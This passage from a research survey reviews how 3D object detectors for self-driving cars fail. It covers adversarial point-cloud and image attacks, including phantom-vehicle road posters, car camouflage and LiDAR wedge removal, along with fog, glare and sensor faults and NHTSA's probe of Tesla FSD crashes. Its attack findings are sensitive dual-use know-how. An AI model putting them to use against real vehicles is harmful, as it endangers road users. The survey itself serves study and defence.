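| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 38.9 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 23.9 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

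The newer detectors were not clearly more robust than the older ones. The two voxel detectors were most vulnerable to moved points, and the two pillar detectors to added points. PillarNeSt and CenterPoint have the same type of head, but PillarNeSt's performance dropped much less when points moved, so the weakness is probably not in the heatmap alone. Pedestrians and two-wheelers fared worse than cars in every white-box test except the PointPillars tests that added or removed points.

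These losses are relative to each detector's own starting score. PointPillars lost little when points moved, but it had less accuracy to lose.

When points were moved in Waymo data, CenterPoint lost 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lost 88.5%, compared with 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. Waymo's LiDAR has 64 beams and nuScenes's has 32, so more beams evidently did not protect the voxel detectors. Zhang, Hou and Yuan had found the opposite when they compared Waymo with KITTI. Under the same perturbation budget, for example, PDV kept 84% of its mAP on Waymo and 62% on KITTI. KITTI's LiDAR also has 64 beams, though Waymo combines data from several LiDARs. The detectors were also trained separately for each dataset, so neither comparison isolates the effect of point density.

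Most of the errors were missed objects rather than false detections. FocalFormer3D, which was designed to reduce misses, missed many more objects when points moved. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that the transformer spreads disturbances from distant points to the features of real objects. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Confidence scores often fell only slightly when the detectors became less accurate. Removing points lowered the detectors' AP for cars by 15% to 26%, but lowered average confidence by only 1% to 6%. Software that checks for a general drop in confidence would probably not have detected the problem.

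The detectors sometimes gave the wrong heading for objects they still found. On nuScenes, heading errors grew much more than errors in position or size. When the attack removed points, FocalFormer3D made fewer outright mistakes but gave some boxes headings far from their true direction. AP on nuScenes matches boxes only by their centres, so it does not measure heading errors. The prediction stage uses the heading, so a car that appears to point across the lane may seem about to change lanes.

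Nearby objects have more points, which should make them harder to attack. Chandorkar and colleagues grouped objects by distance (within 20 m, 20 to 35 m, and 35 to 50 m) and found that nearer objects did hold up better for most combinations of detector and attack. But moving points and the feature attack were about as effective on near objects as on far ones, which matters most for braking.

The researchers measured success per object, excluding objects that a detector had already missed on unchanged data. They counted an attack as successful if the detector assigned the wrong class or its confidence fell below 0.15. Averaged over the four detectors, moving points succeeded for 70% of objects, and the other three white-box attacks succeeded for 48% to 50%.

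All five attacks are digital and four are white-box, so these numbers do not show how often a person at the roadside could achieve the same results. Chandorkar and colleagues also had to train PointPillars for both datasets and PillarNeSt for Waymo themselves, and they acknowledge that their settings may not have been ideal.

### Where the tests disagree

In tests on KITTI, moving points harmed PointPillars, a pillar detector, more than SECOND, a voxel detector. When Gkillas and colleagues moved points by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept 10.6% of its mAP and SECOND kept 65.5%. With a limit of 5 cm, PointPillars kept a third and SECOND kept 91%. Their figures for 10 cm are close to those Zhang, Hou and Yuan reported four years earlier, and the ranking was the same on data from CARLA, a driving simulator. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude the opposite, that pillar detectors withstand moved points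 better than voxel detectors.

KITTI's overlap rule is stricter about size and heading than the nuScenes rule, which could explain part of the difference. But Waymo's scores also depend on overlap, and PointPillars lost only 9.4% on Waymo.

Differences between the attacks are a more likely explanation. The KITTI tests maximised the whole detection loss, including errors of position and size, while Chandorkar and colleagues used a search that lowers confidence. A small drop in performance may only mean that the search was poor, so their results do not outweigh the evidence that PointPillars can fail badly when points move. SECOND's better results may also reflect a weak attack, because the gradient works badly with small voxels. It is therefore too early to call either kind of grid safer.

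The results for LiDAttack differ even more. Chen, Liao and colleagues introduced the attack in *LiDAttack* (2024) and reported that adding ten points was enough to fool PointPillars for 93% of moderately difficult cars on nuScenes. Chandorkar and colleagues used the same method on the same detector and dataset and measured no loss of AP for cars. Gkillas and colleagues found an intermediate effect. Their version, which added 20 points per object, lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI by about a quarter, from 70.4 to 52.5.

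Chen and colleagues counted successes per attacked object, while the other two teams measured accuracy over a dataset. This difference alone cannot explain the gap, because a detector that missed 93% of all cars would have an AP of at most 0.07. The tests must also have differed in the number of objects attacked, the attack's strength or the detector's training.

LiDAttack is only one method, so its weak effect is not enough to show that detectors resist black-box attacks in general, although Chandorkar and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. An attacker can also compute changes on a different network and apply them to the target. Zhang, Hou and Yuan did this with PointRCNN, a detector that works on raw points. Shifts computed for PointRCNN left SECOND with 49.8% of its mAP, compared with 70.8% after shifts computed for SECOND itself. Raw points do not have the gradient problem of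 the voxel grid, which is apparently why the PointRCNN shifts did more damage. The method worked less well on PointPillars, which kept at least 80% of its mAP whichever other detector the shifts were computed for.

### Changes that follow a simple rule

A strong attack can make any network look fragile, so Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tried changes that involve no search at all. They applied simple rules to the points on every object that a detector had found in KITTI, at five levels of increasing difficulty:

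1. Move random points in random directions.
2. Move random points towards the centre of the object.
3. Move the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or remove points at random.
5. Add or remove points at the outer edge.

The first level had no significant effect on any of the six detectors. When the changes affected half of an object's points, the detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at the second level and less than half at the fifth. Pedestrians were again the most vulnerable, and no type of detector was clearly better than the others.

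The steep drop after the first level may have more to do with how far the points could move than with whether the shifts were random or directed. At the first level, a point could move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, which is 4.7 cm for the example car. At the second and third levels, it could move all the way to the centre of the car.

These changes are also large. At the fifth level, half of a car's points can be missing, although Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari note that a person can still recognise the car. But the test is closer to everyday conditions than a gradient search. They give the example of a leaf that drifts past the LiDAR and hides half of a car. A leaf could do this to one object at a time, whereas their test altered every detected object in the scene.

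### Which points a detector relies on

*Hi-ALPS* bases its rules on the assumption that an object's outline matters most. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) tested this by calculating how much each point contributed to a detection. They shrank the object's points towards a reference position in small steps, recorded the gradient at each step, and added up the results over thousands of scenes to get one map per object class.

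For cars 5 to 8 m away, the detectors relied mostly on the edges and corners of the bounding box. PointPillars depended most on one corner, and SECOND on an L-shaped area along two sides. This makes sense because a LiDAR measures only the surfaces facing it, and the edges of those surfaces determine where the box should go.

To check the maps, You and colleagues removed or displaced the points within narrow wedges of the LiDAR's view, much as some forms of laser interference do. Choosing the wedges that the map marked as important hid 96.6% of nearby cars on nuScenes. With the same number of wedges, digital imitations of two earlier methods, which concentrate on the middle of the object, hid 78.3% and 73.5%. Three wedges were enough to hide 97% of pedestrians. Removing the points had almost the same effect as displacing them in the same wedges.

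Chandorkar and colleagues found less of a difference between an object's outline and the rest of it. They shrank each correct box to 80% of its size, so that about half of the object's points were inside the smaller box and half outside, and attacked each half separately. In most of the five worst-affected combinations of detector and attack, both halves were similarly vulnerable. The two findings are compatible because the "inner" half can include sloping windows and other parts of a car's surface, and the smaller box extends close to the corners that mattered most in the maps. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, the smaller box begins 40 cm from each end and 20 cm from each side.

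You et al. report that distant cars are easier to hide, with five one-degree wedges hiding 94.5% of cars at about 25 m. Geometry explains part of this. Seen from behind, a car 2 m wide spans about 4.6 degrees at that distance, so five wedges can cover all of it. At 6 m, the same car spans about 19 degrees, so the attacker has to choose which part to cover.

A map of the parts of a car that matter most to one detector also worked on another. An attack using the map for PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, and a map made from KITTI worked as well on nuScenes as one made from nuScenes. At least for these two detectors, an attacker can therefore predict which parts matter most without knowing which detector a vehicle uses.

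## How changed images mislead camera-based 3D detection

A camera-based detector, unlike a LiDAR detector, estimates distance from how objects look, so changing an object's appearance can move its predicted bounding box by metres.

### How a detector estimates distance from one image

In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, light travels in straight lines through a single small hole. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead then appears

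u = f × X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A point twice as far away and twice as far to the side lands on the same pixel. The pixel therefore fixes the object's direction but not its distance, an ambiguity that *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes as a lack of metric scale.

The object's size can resolve the ambiguity. If H is its real height in metres and h is its height in the image in pixels, then

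Z = f × H / h

*MonoDGP* (2024) uses this relation, assuming a level camera. Some detectors estimate both heights and apply the formula, while others learn to predict depth directly.

Distant objects have a small h, so an error of one pixel matters more. Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels, close to that of KITTI's cameras, and the car ahead is 1.5 m high:

| True distance | Height in the image | Estimate if h is 1 pixel too small | Estimate if h is 3 pixels too small |
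|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 54 pixels | 20.4 m | 21.2 m |
| 40 m | 27 pixels | 41.5 m | 45.0 m |
| 60 m | 18 pixels | 63.5 m | 72.0 m |

For small errors, the range error is about Z² × Δh / (f × H), where Z is the distance to the object, Δh is the error in its image height in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels, and H is the object's real height. The range error therefore grows with the square of the distance. At 60 m, a one-pixel error shifts the box by 3.5 m. For a car 4 m long, the shifted box has an IoU of only 0.07 with the true one, so under KITTI's rule it counts as both a missed object and a false detection.

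On KITTI, *GUPNet++* (2023) reports average errors of 3.1 pixels for the height of cars in the image and 8.3 cm for their real height. The pixel error averages near and far cars and is probably smaller for far ones, so 72 m is a pessimistic estimate. An error of 8.3 cm in real height alone shifts the estimated distance of a car at 60 m by 3.3 m. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) calls this effect error amplification.

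*Rethinking Geometric Depth* shows that the formula is also biased towards placing large vehicles too near, because an object's height in the image gives the distance to the side facing the camera, not to its centre. For a 12 m bus seen from behind, the difference is 6 m.

*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test on images from the CARLA simulator. Replacing parts of the predicted boxes with their true values showed that depth was the largest source of error.

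### From several images to one map

The cars that recorded nuScenes have six cameras covering all directions. Many newer detectors combine images from such cameras into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of the ground in which each cell holds features for one spot. They then detect objects in this map, much as a LiDAR detector does.

BEVDet, a widely studied detector, estimates a depth for each part of an image and places that part's features at that distance along the line of sight. A wrong depth therefore puts the features in the right direction but at the wrong distance. If the cells of the bird's-eye-view grid are 60 cm wide, a depth error of 3.5 m moves the features by about six cells.

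BEVFormer, which is also commonly tested, works in the opposite direction. For each cell of the map, it calculates where that cell would appear in the images and collects features from those locations. It needs no explicit depth estimate, but cells along the same line of sight use the same pixels, so the network still has to learn which cell contains the object. BEVFormer and BEVDet4D, an extension of BEVDet, also use features from earlier frames.

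### Why a patch has to work from many views

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers only part of the scene, so an attacker can print it and attach it to a car or lay it on the road. The attacker cannot control how the camera records it. Printing and shade change its colours, the viewing angle changes its apparent shape, and glare or fog can hide its details.

Distance matters most for a pattern lying flat. For a camera 1.5 m above the ground, again with a focal length of 720 pixels, a poster 4 m long on the road covers about 45 rows of pixels when its centre is 10 m ahead and about 5 when it is 30 m ahead. Researchers therefore judge a patch by its average effect over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. A pattern that has to work across all these conditions is usually weaker in any one view than a pattern tuned to that view.

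An attack must meet further conditions to fool a 3D detector. Neighbouring cameras can see the same patch from different angles and supply features to the same part of the map, so a patch that hides a car in one image may leave enough evidence in the other for the detector to find it. A phantom object has to stay in one place on the road as the ego vehicle approaches, or the tracker may discard it. A detector that uses earlier frames may retain evidence from before the patch took effect.

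### The 2023 studies and what later work changed

Later work built on two 2023 studies that used only edited images. One of them, *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found that camera detectors with a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map were more robust to blur and other ordinary image faults than those without one, but generally less robust to adversarial changes. Changing each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut BEVFormer's mean average precision (mAP) from 37.0 to 6.3. The changes produced strong features in empty parts of the map, along with many detections of objects that weren't there.

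Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attacked the predicted class and position separately. When they altered pixels to change the class, BEVDet's mAP fell to 5.6, below the 8.6 of FCOS3D, which processes each image separately. When they attacked position, heading and speed, BEVDet scored 10.6 and FCOS3D 5.2. A BEV map therefore seems to help against attacks on position but not against attacks on class. Zhu and colleagues attacked the whole training loss at once, which may be why they reached a less favourable conclusion.

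Zhu and colleagues also fixed patches to objects in three dimensions and calculated how each camera would see them. They measured the effect with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and heading. The 5% patches, tuned separately for each frame, cut BEVFormer's score from 45.0 to 14.8. When each patch had to stay the same for a whole scene, the score fell only from 47.9 to 35.0. The comparison is rough because the frame-by-frame test covered only objects seen by two cameras, but it suggests that single-frame results overstate what a printed patch can do.

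Using earlier frames can help or harm a detector when images are altered. When Xie and colleagues altered only the current frame, BEVDepth, a relative of BEVDet, scored 21.4 with a clean earlier frame and 14.9 without one. When they altered every frame, BEVFormer scored slightly lower with earlier frames (14.5) than without them (15.9).

Cui, Tan and colleagues (*AdvMTO*, November 2026) digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and confirmed that earlier frames affect detection. BEVFormer detected the normal cone with an average confidence of 0.79. Adversarial colours lowered this to 0.24 when they appeared only in the current frame, and to 0.10 when they also appeared in earlier frames. A real object keeps its colours from frame to frame, so earlier frames offer less protection against an adversarially coloured object than against a brief digital edit.

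But the colours may not work from farther away. With a pattern tuned at 6.5 m, BEVFormer's confidence was 0.07 at 6.5 m and 0.60 at 10 m, so an approaching vehicle could detect the cone before the pattern takes effect. Turning the cone by 45 degrees also raised the confidence above 0.5.

### AdvRoad: a poster that looks like asphalt

AdvRoad, an attack from *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026), is meant to make a detector report a vehicle that is not there, whereas most patches are meant to hide an object. The attacker lays a 2 m by 4 m poster on the road and does not touch any vehicle. The poster's texture resembles the road surface so that human drivers do not notice it. The main tests are white-box.

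For the digital tests, Wang and colleagues inserted posters into nuScenes images, 7 to 10 m from the ego vehicle and almost straight ahead or behind. They tested BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, each with two image networks, and made 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with two other posters for comparison.

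| Detector (image network) | AdvRoad | Photo of a real vehicle | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | 62.6 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| BEVDet (Swin-Tiny) | 60.2 | 25.7 | 1.7 |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet-50) | 49.1 | 45.1 | 3.4 |
| BEVDet4D (Swin-Tiny) | 39.1 | 23.4 | 1.4 |
| BEVFormer (ResNet-50) | 44.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| BEVFormer (Swin-Tiny) | 37.3 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%. The photo results show that a detector can mistake a flat picture on the ground for a vehicle even when nobody has tuned the picture to fool it. A real advertisement on the road might cause the same error.

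These figures overstate what one printed poster could achieve, because Wang and colleagues adapted the poster to each test scene. Without this adaptation, the success rate against BEVDet with ResNet-50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%. The confidence threshold of 0.1 is also low, so a vehicle that ignores weak detections would register fewer phantoms.

An earlier poster by the same group, with conspicuous abstract patterns, succeeded in 91% of attempts against BEVDet and 83% against BEVFormer. After further training on examples of the attack, which is developers' usual countermeasure, the earlier poster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad's was still about 20%. AdvRoad's road-like texture makes the attack weaker but harder to counter with such training.

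For the physical trial, Wang and colleagues printed a poster on cheap banner fabric and photographed it with a single front-facing camera. They had trained their own detector for that camera and location. The detector reported a phantom object in 49% of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28% of 276 in shade and 20% of 292 indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering had less effect than lighting, with rates of 40% and 44%.

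According to the supplement to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), colour is the critical factor, because the poster's asphalt-like pattern depends on small differences in shade. Wang and colleagues did not test the poster in rain or darkness, but they expect it to work poorly in both.

Posters also transferred poorly between detectors. In a digital black-box test, some posters made for BEVFormer created phantoms in as few as 2.4% of attempts against BEVDet-family detectors. The attacker would therefore need to know roughly what kind of detector the vehicle uses.

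The phantom might also appear only briefly. On KITTI images, the attack was strongest at 9 to 10 m and weakened both nearer and farther away. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle goes from 10 m to 7 m from the poster in about 0.2 seconds, or two frames at ten frames per second. In slower traffic, the poster would stay in range for longer. Wang and colleagues themselves note that driving software probably treats an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. Based on its success rates, AdvRoad would rate at most medium for continuity on the scale used in the survey *SoK*.

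### Camouflage on a full-size car

A pattern that covers a whole car is visible from every side. In the CARLA simulator, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues compared such camouflage with a smaller patch (*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, 2026). BEVFormer's AP for the car was 0.62 with normal paint, 0.60 with the patch and 0.19 with the camouflage. They did not retune the patch for their setting, so the comparison favours their camouflage.

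They then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it from various distances and angles with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They took 150 samples with normal paint and 150 with the camouflage, and counted how many of the original detections disappeared or no longer overlapped the car by at least 50%. This happened to 50% of detections for the BEVFormer model they had used to design the pattern, 47% for a smaller version, and 64% and 42% for two versions of BEVDet.

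Xie and colleagues found that patches made for BEVDet and BEVDepth had little effect on other detectors, and AdvRoad also transferred poorly. The clearest change from these results is that Lyu and colleagues' pattern worked on detectors they had not used to make it, including some that build their BEV map differently. In their simulations, patterns designed to disturb the car's features in the BEV map transferred much better than those aimed at the final detection scores.

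The camouflage's effect still varied with the view. When the camouflaged car was in one particular direction from the ego vehicle, BEVFormer's AP was almost zero at 40 m but 0.64 at 15 m, no worse than with normal paint. The pattern also fits only one vehicle shape. Further training on 500 simulated samples of the camouflage brought BEVFormer's AP back to 0.62, but the test used the same pattern, so the result does not show that the detector would withstand a new one.

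### An object beside the car

An attacker may be able to mislead a detector by adding objects to the scene, without changing the target vehicle. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) digitally placed cylinders 2 m high and 60 cm wide next to vehicles in nuScenes images. Plain grey cylinders lowered BEVDet's mAP from 30.9 to 27.5, mainly by blocking the view. Cylinders with an adversarial shape and pattern lowered it to 16.0. A single adversarial cylinder at a random position 7 to 27 m away lowered it to 24.3, compared with 30.0 for a grey one.

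Li and colleagues also tested GeoBEV, a more accurate camera detector that learned depth from LiDAR data during training. Xie and colleagues had concluded that better depth estimates make a detector more robust, because BEVDepth, trained in a similar way, scored 40% higher under attack than BEVDet. But GeoBEV and BEVDet both lost 42% of their mAP compared with their scores beside grey cylinders, so better depth estimates evidently do not protect against every kind of attack.

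Li and colleagues tested the pattern physically by printing it on a cylinder and moving one camera on a tripod between six positions to imitate a six-camera vehicle. In their examples, BEVDet shifted the box of a nearby car, reported an extra car or mistook the cylinder for two pedestrians. In one case, the cylinder affected a detection in a view where it was not visible, which can happen because BEVDet combines all the views into one map. The examples show that the effect can occur in the physical world, but Li and colleagues give no physical success rate. They found the printed pattern weaker than the digital one because printers cannot reproduce all the colours.

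None of the three physical trials measured how long an error lasted as a vehicle drove towards the object, or whether the error would have changed the vehicle's path.

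## Weather, glare and sensor faults

Fog, low sun and dirt can degrade sensor data for minutes or hours without anyone intending it. A fog bank affects every frame until the vehicle leaves it, often in several sensors at once, while a poster on the road affects only a few frames.

### Fog, rain, snow and dust

Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which scatter light out of its path. If fog removes a fraction α of the light per metre, the share that remains after R metres is e^(−αR). The camera also receives light that the fog itself scatters towards it, so the brightness it records for an object is

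I = J e^(−αR) + A (1 − e^(−αR))

where J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. As R grows, every object fades towards the same grey. LiDAR light has to travel out and back, so its share is e^(−2αR).

Meteorologists usually define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes α about 3/V. For a visibility of 100 m, and assuming that fog scatters the LiDAR's infrared light about as much as visible light, the formulas give:

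| Distance to the object | Contrast left in the camera image | LiDAR signal left, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 30 m | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 80 m | 9% | 0.8% |

The LiDAR receives echoes from number plates and reflectors at greater distances than from dark paint. A distant car therefore shrinks to a few points before it disappears, and the detector misses it. Droplets close to the LiDAR also reflect light back and add false points around the ego vehicle. Radar is much less affected because its wavelength is about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does.

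Rain makes asphalt act partly as a mirror, so laser light glances off it instead of returning to the sensor, and the point cloud loses part of the road surface. Drops on the camera's cover glass bend the light and distort patches of the image. At motorway speed, a lorry throws up spray that travels behind it. If the spray returns enough laser light, the detector may report a phantom vehicle there or stretch the lorry's bounding box backwards. A tracker has trouble rejecting such a phantom because it lasts for many frames and moves at a plausible speed.

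Snowflakes produce scattered LiDAR points, mostly near the sensor, and snow that settles on the sensor blocks it. Dust and smoke form dense patches with sharp edges. A LiDAR can measure the surface of a dust cloud as if it were solid and record nothing of the car inside it, so the detector can report a phantom object and miss the car at the same time.

Bad weather also lengthens stopping distances. A car at 30 mph needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. In the fog described in the table, an object keeps 46% of its contrast at 26 m but only 22% at 51 m, so on a wet road the detector has to find the object earlier, when it is fainter.

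Vassilev and colleagues tested, mostly in the CARLA simulator, whether five 2D object detectors could recognize a stop sign in time for a car to stop. They counted the car as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached a threshold while there was still room to stop. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and the effect grew with distance. Partly covered signs were even harder to detect in bad weather. Recordings from a test vehicle supported the general pattern, but not the exact sizes of the losses. The detectors did not estimate the sign's position in 3D, so the test covers missed objects but not misplaced ones.

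### Low sun and dirty lenses

The sun is about half a degree wide, which is only 7 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels. But sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on any dirt in front of it, which can saturate pixels over a much wider area. Where pixels are saturated, a car and the sky have the same maximum value, and later processing cannot restore the difference. On a straight road towards a setting sun, distant traffic appears in this area, and a car 60 m away is only 18 pixels high. A shorter exposure keeps more detail near the sun but darkens the rest of the image.

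A LiDAR's filter blocks most light outside the sensor's own wavelength, but the sunlight that gets through adds noise and shortens the range at which the LiDAR can detect a weak echo. Sunlight has practically no effect on radar.

Dirt on a sensor keeps blocking the same part of its view as the scene moves. A splash of mud that blocks 5 degrees of a LiDAR's view can hide the whole rear of a 2 m wide car more than 23 m away, as long as the car stays in that direction. When the ego vehicle follows another car along a straight road, the direction hardly changes, so the detector can miss the car in every frame.

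### Lost beams and misaligned sensors

If every second LiDAR beam fails, only two or three beams cross an adult standing 50 m away, instead of about five. A failed laser removes the same row from every sweep, so later sweeps do not fill the gaps.

Misalignment leaves each sensor's data intact but puts it in the wrong place. If a LiDAR is turned 1 degree on its mount, every object 50 m away appears 87 cm to the side of its true position. At 29 m the shift is half a metre, enough to fail KITTI's matching rule for the example car. The detector's confidence may not fall, because the points still have the normal shape of a car.

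In a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, a 1 degree misalignment between the two sensors shifts the LiDAR points by about 13 pixels in the image. A pedestrian 60 cm wide is only 9 pixels wide at 50 m, so the network combines the pedestrian's LiDAR points with image features from the background. Timing errors have a similar effect. If the image is a tenth of a second older than the point cloud, a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s appears in two places half a metre apart.

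### Measuring the loss with simulated corruptions

In 2023, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark by altering the recordings in KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. According to Song and colleagues, it has 27 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and the altered datasets are called KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise, missing points, motion, changes to individual objects, and misalignment in space or time.

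The benchmark averages AP over the set C of corruptions and the five severities s:

AP_cor = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP_c,s

The relative corruption error is the share of the original accuracy that the detector loses:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

Suppose a detector has an AP of 80 on clean data and 76, 72, 62, 46 and 24 at the five levels of simulated fog. Its average AP in fog is 56, a relative error of 30%, but at the worst level it loses 70% of its clean AP. A single average across corruption types also weights rare and common corruptions equally, although drivers encounter rain far more often than a failed sensor.

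Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors and found that corruptions caused by motion, such as errors in correcting the point cloud for the vehicle's own movement, harmed detection most overall. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. On KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, Song and colleagues found that detectors combining cameras and LiDAR were more robust than those using one type of sensor. But they warn against comparing overall averages between kinds of detector, because each kind is tested on a different set of corruptions. LiDAR-only detectors, for example, are not tested on camera noise.

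Robo3D, another benchmark from 2023, focuses on LiDAR and has eight corruptions, including wet ground, missing beams and interference from other LiDARs. Song and colleagues describe another LiDAR benchmark, which applies 25 corruptions to all 7,481 KITTI training scenes. Each corruption has six levels, the lowest being unchanged data, which gives 1,122,150 examples in total.

Simulated fog follows formulas like those above, so it can reproduce how evenly spread fog weakens a signal, but real fog is patchy. Real weather also usually causes several problems at once. On a winter afternoon, low sun, spray, a wet road and salt on the lens can all affect the same frame. Dirt and glare are dangerous because they persist across frames, and a simulation that adds new random noise to each frame leaves this out. Simulated corruptions are therefore more useful for finding a detector's weak points than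 for predicting its accuracy in a particular storm.

Song and colleagues list several datasets recorded in real bad weather, including Ithaca365, which has scenes in rain and snow. But a busy street never has exactly the same traffic in snow as in sunshine, so researchers cannot easily tell how much of a detector's drop in performance is due to the snow.

### Mist and smoke recorded with a real LiDAR

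In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (AAAI 2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of water mist and smoke by recording the same parked car with and without them. They placed a 32-beam LiDAR 10 m from the car in an open factory building and sprayed mist on each of the car's four sides in turn. They used four water pressures and four distances between mist and car, from 2 to 8 m, and recorded each combination for about three minutes. They also released smoke on each side. They measured how much of the car the mist hid by counting the LiDAR points on it before and during spraying. The resulting dataset is called ROLiD.

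A network that generates moving clouds of points was trained on 1,964 recorded samples of mist and 664 of smoke. The detectors were not tested directly on these recordings. The generated mist was closer to the real recordings (a Chamfer distance of 0.02) than the generated smoke was (0.11). Mist from an earlier type of generator was much further from them (1.56).

The team then attached the generated clouds to cars in KITTI and nuScenes. Where a cloud point and a car point lay in the same direction, they kept only the nearer one, to simulate a droplet blocking the beam. They chose the attachment method and cloud density that made the detector fail most often. Across twelve detectors and detector versions, mist succeeded in 83% to 95% of attempts and smoke in 76% to 93%. PointPillars on KITTI failed in 93% of attempts with mist and 87% with smoke. For CenterPoint with 10 cm voxels on nuScenes,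 both figures were about 87%.

Zheng and colleagues searched for harmful settings and placed each cloud directly on the target, so these rates do not measure the chance of missing a car on a misty road. The blocking rule may also be too strict, because light can pass through thin mist and many LiDARs can record a second echo from the car behind it. Still, a cloud with roughly the right position and density was enough to hide a car from these detectors in simulation, so an attacker would not need a precisely shaped object.

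### Detecting that a sensor is degraded

When the detector returns no box, the road may be empty or the sensor may be unable to measure what is on it. A planner that receives only a list of objects cannot distinguish the two cases. Many vehicles therefore have separate software that monitors the quality of the sensor data and can slow or stop the vehicle or hand control to a driver.

Software that monitors a LiDAR for degradation can count missing echoes and compare the sensor's current range with its normal range. For a camera, it can measure contrast, blur and saturated pixels, or use a network trained on images labelled as fog, glare or dirt. Each method raises an alarm when its output crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too sensitive, the alarm goes off at every sunset and the driver learns to ignore it, but a threshold that is not sensitive enough delays the alarm until it is too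 late.

The stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives an idea of how late is too late. For speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, the distance in metres is

d = s r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f)

At 105 km/h on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75), a driver who needs two seconds to react travels about 58 m before braking and 59 m while braking. The warning therefore has to come at least 117 m before the obstacle, which is about four seconds of travel at that speed. A driver who has stopped watching the road will probably need longer.

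### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented road case concerns this kind of monitoring. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using cameras alone. It is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it continuously. Topka (2025), head of the defects office at the US road safety regulator NHTSA, pointed out to Tesla that its manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

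NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The one fatal crash happened just after 5 p.m. in late November 2023 on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and two people got out of a Toyota to help with the traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, Carscoops reports.

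Arizona police attributed the crash to sun in the driver's eyes and did not charge the driver. If they are right, the low sun blinded both the cameras and the driver supervising the system. The crash is therefore poor evidence that an unassisted driver would have done better, but it shows that a human supervisor is not an independent backup for cameras when both depend on visible light from the same direction.

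In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). NHTSA is also reviewing six more recent incidents.

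In the crashes it examined, NHTSA found that FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, again with late alerts or none. NHTSA reports that in each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". These failures are the closest match on public roads to the missed objects in the benchmarks.

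NHTSA has not decided that the vehicles have a safety defect. Its July 2026 letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect", meaning a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately. The definition excludes general rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. NHTSA suspects, but has not established, that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

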